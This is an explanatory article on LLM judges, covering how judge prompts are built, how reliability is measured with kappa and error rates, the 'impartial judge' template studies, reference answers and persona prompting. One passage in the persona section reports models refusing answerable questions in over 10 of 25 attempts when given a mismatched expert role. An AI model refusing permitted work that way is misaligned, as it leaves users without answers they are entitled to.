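# Role-playing prompts and zero-shot judging: how prompt framing affects the reliability of LLM evaluators

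## What a judge prompt is and how its reliability is measured

In AI evaluation, a judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses an answer, called the candidate answer, from a person or another model. The judge prompt is the text that gives the judge its task. It usually contains a question, the candidate answer and instructions, and very often a sentence that assigns the judge a role. Developers use judges to score benchmarks and compile leaderboards, so a change in the prompt's wording that changes a judge's decisions can also change a published result.

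### Why models judge models

Older automatic scoring compares strings. A program checks whether the candidate answer is identical to a reference answer (one the test makers accept as correct), or counts the words the two share. This can give correct answers low scores and wrong answers high ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives an example of each for ROUGE, a common word-overlap score. When asked what a topographic map shows, a model that answered "elevation" got a low score because the reference answer was "relief", though either word is acceptable. When the question was how many episodes a television season had, "23 episodes" could score well against "24 episodes" because the rest of the answer matched. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a judge because a model may write a name differently from the reference answer, such as "FBI" or "F.B.I." for "Federal Bureau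 of Investigation".

Human raters handle such cases easily, but they are slow and expensive. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which gave the method its name, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) needed 58 people, mostly graduate students, to collect around 3,000 votes on six models' answers to 80 questions. Most of the questions were open-ended and had no reference answer, so string comparison could not replace the raters.

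Zheng and colleagues described three set-ups, which are still the common ones. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, in their case from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a reference answer. On mathematics questions, GPT-4, the strongest judge at the time, accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when given a reference solution that it had worked out separately.

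In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but single scores tend to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes. The two methods can also disagree. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, used Llama-3.1-70B to score answers singly and to compare them in pairs, and the results contradicted each other on 23.32% of pairs, counting equal scores with a clear pairwise winner as a contradiction. A finding about prompts for one set-up may therefore not carry over to another.

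For questions with a settled answer, judges now commonly compare one candidate answer with a reference and return one of two labels. The prompt in *SciEGQA* (2025), a scientific question-answering data set, tells the judge to accept equivalent wording, reject contradictions and missing information, and reply only "correct" or "incorrect". Five different models judge each answer, and the majority label is used.

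### The parts of the prompt and where "impartial judge" comes from

A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, whereas a few-shot prompt also includes worked examples of judging. The role instruction tells the judge who it is or how to behave. The verdict is the judge's decision, and the justification is the short explanation that comes with it. The minimal true-or-false template, covered in the next section, includes all of these elements.

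The usual role instruction can be traced to the templates that Zheng and colleagues printed, which ask the model to "act as an impartial judge". The default templates also tell the judge to be as objective as possible and to give a short explanation before its verdict. Later researchers used similar wording. The prompt in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) begins with "You are a fair and objective judge", and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses "You are an impartial judge".

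Zheng and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether the impartial-judge line makes a judge impartial, because it appears in every template they printed. They varied only the names of the assistants, the worked examples, the reasoning steps and the reference answer. Their default pairwise prompt also tells the judge to avoid position bias, meaning a preference for whichever answer comes first or second. To measure this bias, they gave three judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 made the same choice in both orders in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%, with Claude-v1 favouring the first answer 75% of the time. The instruction clearly did not prevent position bias, although such similar answers make this a harsh test. Without a run that left the instruction out, nobody can tell whether it helped a little.

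Adding three worked examples raised GPT-4's consistency in the same test from 65.0% to 77.5%. But the longer prompt cost four times as much, and the researchers could not rule out that the examples introduced new biases. They kept the zero-shot prompt as their default and warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

### Four things "reliable" can mean

That warning matters because researchers use the word "reliable" for different properties. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty reviewed the literature and found papers that equate reliability with human agreement, papers that equate it with accuracy, and papers that never define it. It helps to keep four questions apart:

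- Does the judge repeat its verdict on the identical prompt?
- Does it keep the verdict when someone rewords the prompt?
- Do other judges reach the same verdict?
- Do people?

The easiest aspect of reliability to test is self-agreement, which is how often a judge repeats its verdict when given the identical prompt again. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The rate was 2.9% on 14 of the tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of these differences may come from position rather than chance. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in the choice of each word) to zero cut the rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

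To test the effect of rewording, Yagubyan wrote a second template with the same meaning, which asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions, and tried both templates on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and question. The sample is small, and the role instruction and the other instructions changed together. Repeating the first template would also have produced some disagreement, so the effect of wording is only the disagreement beyond that amount. A later section explains how to calculate it.

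The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 tasks they both judged, or 76%. Agreement figures like this can vary between runs. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty ran three judges 100 times on one set of questions, changing only the random seed. Agreement among the three mostly stayed between 0.40 and 0.47, but single runs ranged from 0.17 to 1.00. How judges rank can also depend on the material. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that no judge came first on all four of their data sets.

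Most users of a judge ultimately care about how often it agrees with people. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons where neither side declared a tie, and two human experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. Disagreement among people therefore limits how closely a judge can agree with them. On a subjective task, such as rating toxicity or style, careful people may disagree so much that there is no single verdict to match.

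### A judge can be consistent and wrong

A judge that marks every candidate answer "true" gives no information about the answers, even though its verdicts stay the same across repeated runs and rewordings and agree completely with those of any other judge of the same kind.

Real LLM judges can score consistently and still agree poorly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared their scores with those of nine human raters. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated only 0.275 with the human average and were about 23 points too high. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its score on 92.3% of the answers, and its correlation with the human average was 0.340. Noisy human ratings cannot explain these low correlations, because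 the human raters' scores correlated 0.967 with one another on average.

The same pattern appears in a much larger comparison, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges on several benchmarks. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability among the judges checked for it, 0.992 out of 1, but also the strongest position bias of all 21. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of objectively right and wrong answers, its chance-corrected agreement with the correct labels was only 0.289, while the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.875. Weak agreement with the correct labels is therefore a problem with particular judges rather than with LLM judging as a whole, but you can't identify those judges from self-agreement alone.

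Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote does not remove the mistakes it makes consistently. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B picked the better answer on an adversarial benchmark in 46.3% of cases with one vote and 48.2% with five votes, which mostly contained the same mistake.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It can flatter a bad judge. If people accept 90 answers out of 100, the judge that always writes "true" agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the agreement is than chance would produce:

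$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. $p_e$ is the product of the two raters' shares of "true" plus the product of their shares of "false". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, which is the score the always-true judge gets.

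Suppose a judge and a human rater agree on 90 of 100 answers. Both write "true" on 45 and both write "false" on 45, with 5 disagreements in each direction. Each rater uses each label half the time, so $p_e$ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80.

Suppose instead that both write "true" on 85 and both write "false" on 5, again with 5 disagreements each way. Each rater now writes "true" 90% of the time. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so even perfect agreement would exceed chance by only 0.18, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

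| Both true | Both false | Judge true, person false | Judge false, person true | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 81 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 90% | 75.6% | 0.59 |

The lower kappa is partly fair. In the 85-and-5 case, the judge caught only half of the ten answers that the person called false, compared with 45 of 50 in the balanced case, and raw agreement does not show this weakness. But lopsided data lower kappa even when the judge is no worse. The judge in the last row of the table errs on 10% of the true answers and 10% of the false ones, exactly as in the balanced case, yet its kappa is 0.59 instead of 0.80.

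Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if most of their ratings fall in one category. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* works through 60 eye examinations on which two examiners agreed 53 times, or 88%. With 52 joint "yes" ratings and one joint "no", kappa was 0.18. Changing the split to 27 and 26 raised kappa to 0.77, though the number of agreements stayed the same. Safety evaluations often have similarly lopsided ratings because nearly every answer may get the same label, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa measures the wrong thing when the true labels are known, because the aim is then to be right rather than to match another rater.

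Raw agreement and kappa should cover the same items, but sometimes they don't. For the MT-Bench comparisons, Norman and colleagues report raw agreement near 85% and kappas near 0.48, and attribute the gap to chance correction. With the chance level of one third that they cite, however, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. A kappa is also more informative alongside a human figure. In Yang and colleagues, the best judge reached 0.753 on one data set, where people reached 0.920, and 0.620 on another, where people reached 0.562. The second result is lower but compares better with human performance.

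### Pass rate, false acceptance and false rejection

When a judge gives true-or-false verdicts, results tables usually report the pass rate, which is the share of candidate answers the judge accepts as "true". The judge can make two kinds of error: accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

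Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these rates distort the result. Write $\theta$ for the true share of correct answers, $a$ for the false acceptance rate and $r$ for the false rejection rate. The expected pass rate is then

$$p = \theta(1 - r) + (1 - \theta)a$$

In their example, a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If half of the answers are correct, the judge rightly passes 45% of all answers and wrongly passes 15%, for a pass rate of 60%. If 90% are correct, the pass rate is 84%. The pass rate overstates true accuracy below 75% and understates it above 75%, so the gap between weak and strong models looks smaller than it is.

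Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy as $(p - a)/(1 - a - r)$, provided that $a + r < 1$. For the reported 60%, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or the original 50%. Estimating the two error rates requires answers with human labels. In one setting that Lee and colleagues worked through, it took about 200 such answers to narrow the confidence interval to under 10 percentage points.

A judge's pass rate can also match a person's even when the judge makes errors. In the 85-and-5 example, both accept 90 answers, but the judge accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects five correct ones. The same problem arises when comparing two prompts. If a new role instruction raises the pass rate, the judge may have become better at recognising correct answers, or it may have lowered its acceptance threshold, the standard an answer must meet before the judge calls it correct. Both error rates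 are needed to tell which happened.

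## The minimal "impartial judge" prompt and the studies that used it

Sher Badshah and Hassan Sajjad of Dalhousie University used a very short prompt that asked the model to act as an impartial judge and give a true-or-false verdict in two studies of factual question answering, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) and *DAFE* (2025). Both studies compare the LLM judges' verdicts with those of three human annotators. These comparisons provide good evidence of how well the whole prompt worked with the models of the time, but much less evidence of what each part contributed.

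### The template, part by part

The judge receives one message with these parts:

| Part | What the prompt contains | Badshah and Sajjad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a helpful assistant acting as an impartial judge." | To mitigate bias |
| Inputs | The question, the candidate answer and the reference answer | To guide the judge with an answer that people have accepted |
| Task | Decide whether the answer is correct "by comparing it to the Reference Answer" | The same as for the inputs |
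| Verdict | "True" if the answer is correct, otherwise "False" | To separate right from wrong answers, minimise subjective interpretation and simplify automatic scoring |
| Explanation | A request for a brief explanation | None given with the template, though both studies later tested prompts without it |
| Output format | A line for the decision, then a line for the explanation | None given |

The prompt is zero-shot. Badshah and Sajjad left out worked examples so that the same text would suit many tasks, and they cited earlier studies in which examples had done little to help judges.

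They cite Zheng and colleagues for the claim that the role mitigates bias, but Zheng and colleagues never tested this. They also cite role-play prompting, which Kong and colleagues developed for reasoning questions rather than judging.

The 2024 paper justified the binary verdict only by convenience, and the 2025 paper added the point about subjective interpretation. A true-or-false choice spares the judge from deciding between a 6 and a 7, but the judge must still decide how close an answer has to be to the reference, and people can disagree about that too. Neither study compared the binary verdict with a numerical score.

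In one of the 2024 examples of the template in use, the question asks which principle of psychology Amy Cuddy's "power pose" experiments established. Mistral 7B answered with an account of how posture affects confidence. According to the reference answer, the experiments establish nothing because they do not replicate. Llama 3.1 70B, acting as judge, wrote "False" and pointed to the replication problem. The judge did not need to know about that problem beforehand because it was in the reference answer.

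### The 2024 study: three judges and 900 answers

In the first study, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.1 70B each answered 100 questions from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, TriviaQA contains trivia, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The same three models then judged all 900 answers at temperature zero. Three graduate students in language processing also labelled the answers, and their majority label served as the standard.

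Cohen's kappa between a single judge and the human majority ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 on TruthfulQA, from 0.69 to 0.93 on TriviaQA and from 0.71 to 0.90 on HotpotQA. TruthfulQA was also the hardest set for the three human annotators, who agreed unanimously on 82% to 86% of its answers, compared with 93% to 99% on the other two sets.

Badshah and Sajjad recommended a majority vote of the three judges. The vote had a higher kappa than the best single judge in five of the nine combinations of candidate model and question set, the same kappa in two and a lower one in two. Each combination had only 100 answers, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The vote still has the practical advantage that nobody needs to know in advance which judge will be best.

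Badshah and Sajjad also tested whether models preferred their own answers and found no significant sign of it. They attributed this to the reference answers, which give the judge a fixed standard regardless of who wrote the candidate answer, and did not credit the role.

### The 2025 study: five judges and 7,500 answers

The second study added two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral 8x7B, and replaced TruthfulQA with three other sets: AmbigQA (ambiguous questions), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and FreshQA (questions whose answers may change over time). Five models each answered 300 questions from each of five sets, and all five judged the resulting 7,500 answers. Three graduate students again provided the labels. The Dynamic Arbitration Framework for Evaluation (DAFE) calls a third judge when two disagree. It was renamed *CLEV* for publication in December 2025 (Badshah, Moustafa and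 Sajjad, 2025).

The table gives each judge's lowest and highest kappa with the human majority across four candidate models. Badshah and Sajjad did not include FreshQA or DeepSeek's answers in this comparison. The exact-match row is for a program that accepts any answer containing a reference answer word for word.

| Judge | AmbigQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
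| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.46–0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.89–0.94 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.55–0.76 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.78–0.90 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.73–0.84 | 0.40–0.73 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.82–0.91 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.40–0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85–0.89 | 0.83–0.94 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.30–0.47 |
| DAFE | 0.91–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.68–0.85 |
| Exact match | 0.52–0.60 | 0.55–0.61 | 0.37–0.48 | 0.28–0.47 |

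On the first three sets, every judge agreed with people far better than exact match did. Mistral 7B, the smallest judge, stayed above 0.73. GPT-3.5 gave the same verdicts every time when it judged 100 HotpotQA answers five times at temperature zero. The minimal prompt was therefore enough for old and fairly small judges to do well, at least on short factual answers with a reference available. The judges are from the GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 generation, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how models of late 2026 would score.

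The two studies' results are hard to compare because people accepted 91% of Mistral 7B's HotpotQA answers in the 2024 study and only 40% in the 2025 study. According to the 2024 paper, the questions came with context, which may have made them easier to answer.

### Why TriviaQA and FreshQA went badly

Badshah and Sajjad attribute the low TriviaQA kappas partly to lopsided data, since people accepted between 84% and 95% of the answers. They therefore also report macro F1, which gives the "true" and "false" labels equal weight. For each label $c$, the F1 score is

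$$F_{1,c} = \frac{2n_c}{j_c + h_c}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of answers to which both the judge and people gave that label, $j_c$ is the number to which the judge gave it, and $h_c$ is the number to which people gave it. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores, with 1 as the maximum.

The lowest kappa in the table, 0.299, comes from Mistral 7B judging Llama's TriviaQA answers. The published percentages imply that people accepted 284 of the 300 answers, and that Mistral rejected 35 of those and accepted 5 of the 16 wrong ones. Mistral and the human judges therefore agreed on 260 answers, or 87%. F1 is 498/538 = 0.93 for "true" but only 22/62 = 0.35 for "false", because most of the answers Mistral rejected were correct. The macro F1 is 0.64.

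Macro F1 depends on the balance of the data as well. If half of the answers had been wrong and Mistral had made both kinds of error at the same rates, kappa would have been about 0.56 and macro F1 about 0.78. Lopsided data therefore explain a good part of the low score, but probably not all of it, since Mistral's kappas on the other sets are much higher. (The false acceptance rate rests on just 16 wrong answers, so this is a rough estimate.)

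Badshah and Sajjad also blame the reference answers. TriviaQA questions often have several reference answers, which the prompt gives the judge as a comma-separated list, and these seemed to confuse the judges. But AmbigQA questions often have several too, and the judges did well on those.

On FreshQA, macro F1 for single judges ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. Badshah and Sajjad describe judges that accepted outdated answers. In their example, the question was when the New England Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins. The candidate answer was January 1, 2023, and the reference was November 24, 2024, but the judge accepted the candidate answer and wrote that it matched the information provided.

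Accepting stale answers cannot explain all of the disagreement, because some judges were much stricter than the annotators. DeepSeek and Llama accepted 13 to 23 percentage points fewer of the answers from GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Mistral than the annotators did. The human labels are also surprising, because the annotators accepted 82% of Mistral 7B's FreshQA answers and 71% of GPT-3.5's, although only 16% of Mistral's contained a reference answer word for word. Some of the disagreement on FreshQA may therefore come from the labels rather than the judges.

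### Calling a third judge only when two disagree

DAFE starts with two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, and accepts their verdict if they agree. If they disagree, GPT-3.5 also judges the answer, using the same kind of prompt, and its verdict breaks the tie. The first two judges disagreed on 1,318 of the 7,500 answers, or 18%. The rate was 8% on HotpotQA and 36% on FreshQA.

In all 16 combinations of candidate model and question set in the kappa table, DAFE agreed with people more closely than the best single judge. The gain in kappa ranged from 0.014 to 0.137 and was largest on TriviaQA. On FreshQA, DAFE's macro F1 was between 0.83 and 0.94. GPT-4o, a more powerful judge, did worse alone than DAFE on GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers, with a macro F1 of 0.784 compared with 0.887.

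A likely reason is that the models made different mistakes. In a sample of errors, Mistral 7B tended to ignore the reference and invent reasons for its verdict, while GPT-3.5 and Mixtral applied the reference's wording too rigidly. A vote can cancel mistakes that only one judge makes. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from a single model mostly contain the same mistake. Voting also doesn't help when the first two judges are both wrong, because DAFE then never calls the third.

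With two possible verdicts, DAFE must give the same result as a majority vote of all three judges, because the third judge can't outvote the first two when they agree and decides the result when they disagree. Badshah and Sajjad compared the two methods and found nearly equal scores, but for Mixtral's TriviaQA answers macro F1 was 0.88 with DAFE and 0.95 with the full vote. They attribute such gaps to cases where both the first judges and the third were wrong. That can't be right, since the same errors would have lowered the full vote's score too. Either some verdicts changed between runs or the calculation contains a mistake.

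DAFE is therefore cheaper than a full vote but no more accurate. It needed 82% fewer calls to the third judge, and the 1,318 calls to GPT-3.5 cost an estimated $0.59.

### Judging without the reference answer

Badshah and Sajjad also asked four of the judges to assess correctness from the question and the candidate answer, without the reference answer. The human labels stayed the same. When GPT-3.5 judged its own HotpotQA answers, macro F1 fell from 0.987 to 0.521. The share of answers it accepted rose from 52.7% to 85.7%, although people accepted 54.0%.

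Together, these percentages imply the following counts for the 300 answers:

| Verdict and human label | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer accepted | 158 | 149 |
| Correct answer rejected | 4 | 13 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 0 | 108 |
| Wrong answer rejected | 138 | 30 |

Without the reference, the false acceptance rate rose from 0% to 78%, while the false rejection rate rose only from 2% to 8%. GPT-3.5 had written these answers itself, so it presumably lacked the knowledge to spot many of the errors.

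Every judge also did worse without the reference on AmbigQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Macro F1 was between 0.86 and 0.99 with the reference and between 0.43 and 0.73 without it. Having the reference affected the scores much more than the choice of judge did.

Badshah and Sajjad's figures show almost no change on TriviaQA, although they write that performance deteriorated on all tasks. Llama's macro F1 on its own answers was 0.772 both times, and the change was under 0.05 in 15 of the 16 combinations of judge and candidate. Perhaps the judges could already answer most of the questions without the reference lists, or were making little use of the lists. The second explanation would also fit their weak results on TriviaQA.

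A follow-up paper, *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025), confirmed that judges accept too many answers when they rely only on their own knowledge. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged answers to AmbigQA and HotpotQA questions without references, and their agreement with human judgments was often below a kappa of 0.40. In one case, the judges accepted "Erica Campbell" as the singer of the theme song for the television show *Half & Half*, but a web search showed that the singer was Melonie Daniels.

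SAGE replaces the reference answer with search results. The judge writes a query, summarises the results, considers whether they are sufficient and refines the query. After three rounds it gives a true-or-false verdict. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own AmbigQA answers, kappa rose from 0.38 without a search to 0.65 with a single plain search and 0.91 with the full procedure. On HotpotQA it rose from 0.38 to 0.70. The gain shows that these judges lacked information, which an instruction to be impartial does not provide. The full procedure takes about 26 seconds per answer, compared with under 2 for an ordinary judge.

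### Truth or match with the reference

One HotpotQA question asks which comic book was "also written by the writer of Crossed". GPT-3.5 answered *The Boys*, correctly explaining that Garth Ennis wrote both. But the reference answer is *Preacher*, another Ennis series, and the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, output "False". Its explanation was that Ennis did write *Crossed*, but that the answer "fails to consider other works written by Garth Ennis".

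The question has several right answers, but the reference lists only one. The verdict is a false rejection if "correct" means true, but it is right if "correct" means matching the reference, though the explanation is still poor. The template doesn't make clear which meaning applies, because it instructs the judge to decide whether the answer is correct by comparing it with the reference.

The human annotators had much the same instructions. In 2024, an answer had to address the question and align well with the reference. In 2025, annotators could look up facts online, but the reference was to "remain the primary basis for evaluation". The high kappas therefore mainly show that judges and people agreed on which answers matched the reference. If people also reject *The Boys*, the judge's rejection counts as agreement, and GPT-3.5 loses a point for a true answer. Fixing this would take a more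 complete list of reference answers or a better question, because closer agreement with the annotators would leave the error in place.

Two TruthfulQA cases from the 2024 study show how much a verdict can depend on the reference answer. Asked for Neil Armstrong's exact words on the moon, a candidate model left out the "a" in "one small step for a man". People accepted the answer and the judges rejected it. Badshah and Sajjad sided with the judges, even though the verdict counts as an error in their kappa. The other question was what dreams reveal about us, and the reference answer was "I have no comment", which gave the judges nothing to compare a substantive answer with. GPT-3.5 accepted a long answer about theories of dreaming, while Mistral 7B rejected it despite calling it a valid answer to the question.

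Judges can also make the opposite mistake and rely on their own recall instead of the reference. One question in the 2025 study was which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. The candidate answer and the reference were both Hermann Müller, but Mistral 7B rejected the answer and named Gustav Stresemann as the signer.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this systematically by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. If the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be an unrelated person called Joyce John II. The judge should then accept a candidate answer that names Joyce John II and reject one that names Buffon, since its task is to compare answers with the reference. With random replacements on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0%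 to 36.2%. The most common failure, as in the Müller case, was rejecting an answer that matched the reference.

When the replacement reference was the judge's own mistaken answer to the question, the drop in accuracy nearly vanished. This suggests that the judges can compare an answer with a wrong reference, and that the drop comes from a conflict between the reference and what the model learned in training.

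In tests by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points. This suggests that more capable judges can escape the problem, although the researchers conclude that they do not. A reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also lost much less than the ordinary version, 13.8 points against 49.3 on the science questions. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when judging answers, and suggests that newer models may be worse. It bases this on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in a different task, so the direct test of GPT-5 as a judge is better evidence.

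Users would not always want the judge to side with the reference, though. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the candidate answer explained that the two children have no names. The reference was for a different reading, about who played the girl in the 2003 film. Gemini accepted the candidate answer, which is right on the more obvious reading, but the researchers had to count this as an error because the answer did not match the reference. In the *Crossed* case, by contrast, Llama followed the reference and rejected a true answer.

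### The role stayed in every prompt test

Badshah and Sajjad test the prompt's wording in both of their studies, but they report no run with a different role or with none. The 2024 paper prints three variants, called open, detailed and close, which change the explanation, the criteria and the wording of the true-or-false choice. All three begin with the same impartial-judge sentence as the main template. The tests in the 2025 paper add worked examples, drop the explanation or put it before the verdict.

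The judges might therefore have agreed with people just as well if the prompt had never mentioned impartiality. The reference answer made a large difference, since removing it raised the pass rate and lowered agreement on most of the question sets. None of these studies tested the effect of removing the role, so the claim that it mitigates bias remains an assumption.

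## Naming a role: impartial judge, expert or no role at all

### The role-play method that judge papers cite

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether a chatbot would do better at arithmetic and logic puzzles if it first took on a suitable role, such as a maths teacher. Badshah and Sajjad cite the resulting paper, *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, for role-play prompting.

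Their method has two steps. First, the user sends a message saying that the model is an excellent maths teacher and the user is one of its students. The model replies in character and promises to explain things clearly. The researchers sample several such replies and keep the most immersive one. Then they put the message and the chosen reply before every test question, so that each question comes after the model has accepted the role.

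Kong and colleagues tested role prompting mainly on a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, where it beat plain prompting on 10 of 12 sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task of joining the last letters of several words. They think the role works by getting the model to reason step by step. On the last-letter task, the line "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy to 53.2% without a role. Many newer models reason before they answer anyway, so these gains are mostly of historical interest.

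A one-sentence role improved accuracy much less. When the prompt only told the model that it was a maths teacher and asked it to answer, the model scored 57.1% on AQuA, with nine more correct answers out of 254 than with no role. The role did not have to fit the task. With the full two-step method, the model scored 59.8% both as a farmer and as a police officer whose description included enforcing the law impartially. The officer is the closest role to an impartial judge in these experiments, but impartiality is very unlikely to have helped with algebra. On AQuA, only the two roles that described someone bad at maths scored below the prompt with no role.

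"Impartial judge" in a judge prompt resembles the weak one-sentence version, since the model never replies in character. Badshah and Sajjad's template puts the verdict before the explanation, so any step-by-step reasoning the role prompted in the written answer would come too late to change the verdict. Comparing an answer with a reference is also a different task from working out an answer. Kong and colleagues did not test judging or bias, so their results can't show that a role makes a judge less biased.

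### What a role could change

A role might supply information that the rest of the prompt lacks. "Registered dietitian", for example, suggests professional guidelines and what a client needs to hear. If roles help in this way, they should help less when the prompt spells out the criteria. "Impartial judge" adds little such information, because it names no field or criterion and the template already specifies what to compare.

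Naming a role might also change only the tone of the justifications, making them sound more professional while the verdicts stay the same. A developer who read only the justifications could easily mistake this for better judging.

The role may also move the acceptance threshold. A judge told it is an expert may reject answers that would satisfy a layperson, which would reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. The next section covers prompts that explicitly ask for strictness or leniency, which are a more direct test of this.

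Or the role might have no effect, in which case adding it would change verdicts no more than rerunning the same prompt would.

A role prompt that makes a judge more impartial should reduce specific biases, which overall agreement with people is too broad to show. In pairwise comparison, the judge should change its choice less often when the two answers swap places. When it scores a single answer, it should be less inclined to favour its own answers, or long and confident ones.

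### Expert roles on questions with known answers

Researchers have studied roles for models that answer questions far more than roles for judges. Their results are still relevant to judging, because a judge without a reference answer more or less has to answer the question itself.

Knowledge at Wharton reports that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt, according to Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*. The repeats strengthen the design because a model may answer the same hard question correctly only a few times in 25. Except in Gemini 2.0 Flash, expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. Telling the models to answer like a toddler lowered accuracy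 in four of the six.

The wrong expert role could also lead to refusals. In some cases, a model refused to answer a question in more than 10 of 25 attempts, citing a lack of expertise. A judge that refuses gives no verdict, so a narrow role is risky when the questions cover many fields.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Their expert prompts were short, such as "You are an expert in math". In most cases, the expert role made no significant difference. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, it either helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks.

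They also gave the models details that should not matter, such as a name or a favourite colour. This significantly changed accuracy on 14% to 59% of the tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. The measure takes the worst of twelve names or six colours, which exaggerates the typical harm, but names and colours also lowered accuracy on average in a regression over all the personas. Luz de Araujo and colleagues then tried telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers, along with two variants in which the model first answered without a persona and then revised its answer. These remedies made the two largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, less sensitive to the details, but tended to make the smaller ones perform worse. Small models may also fail to follow an instruction to be impartial, since that too requires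 them to disregard something.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. One of their examples asks for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Mistral 7B correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but with a maths persona it added 3 and 6 and counted nine outcomes. Hu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that a persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

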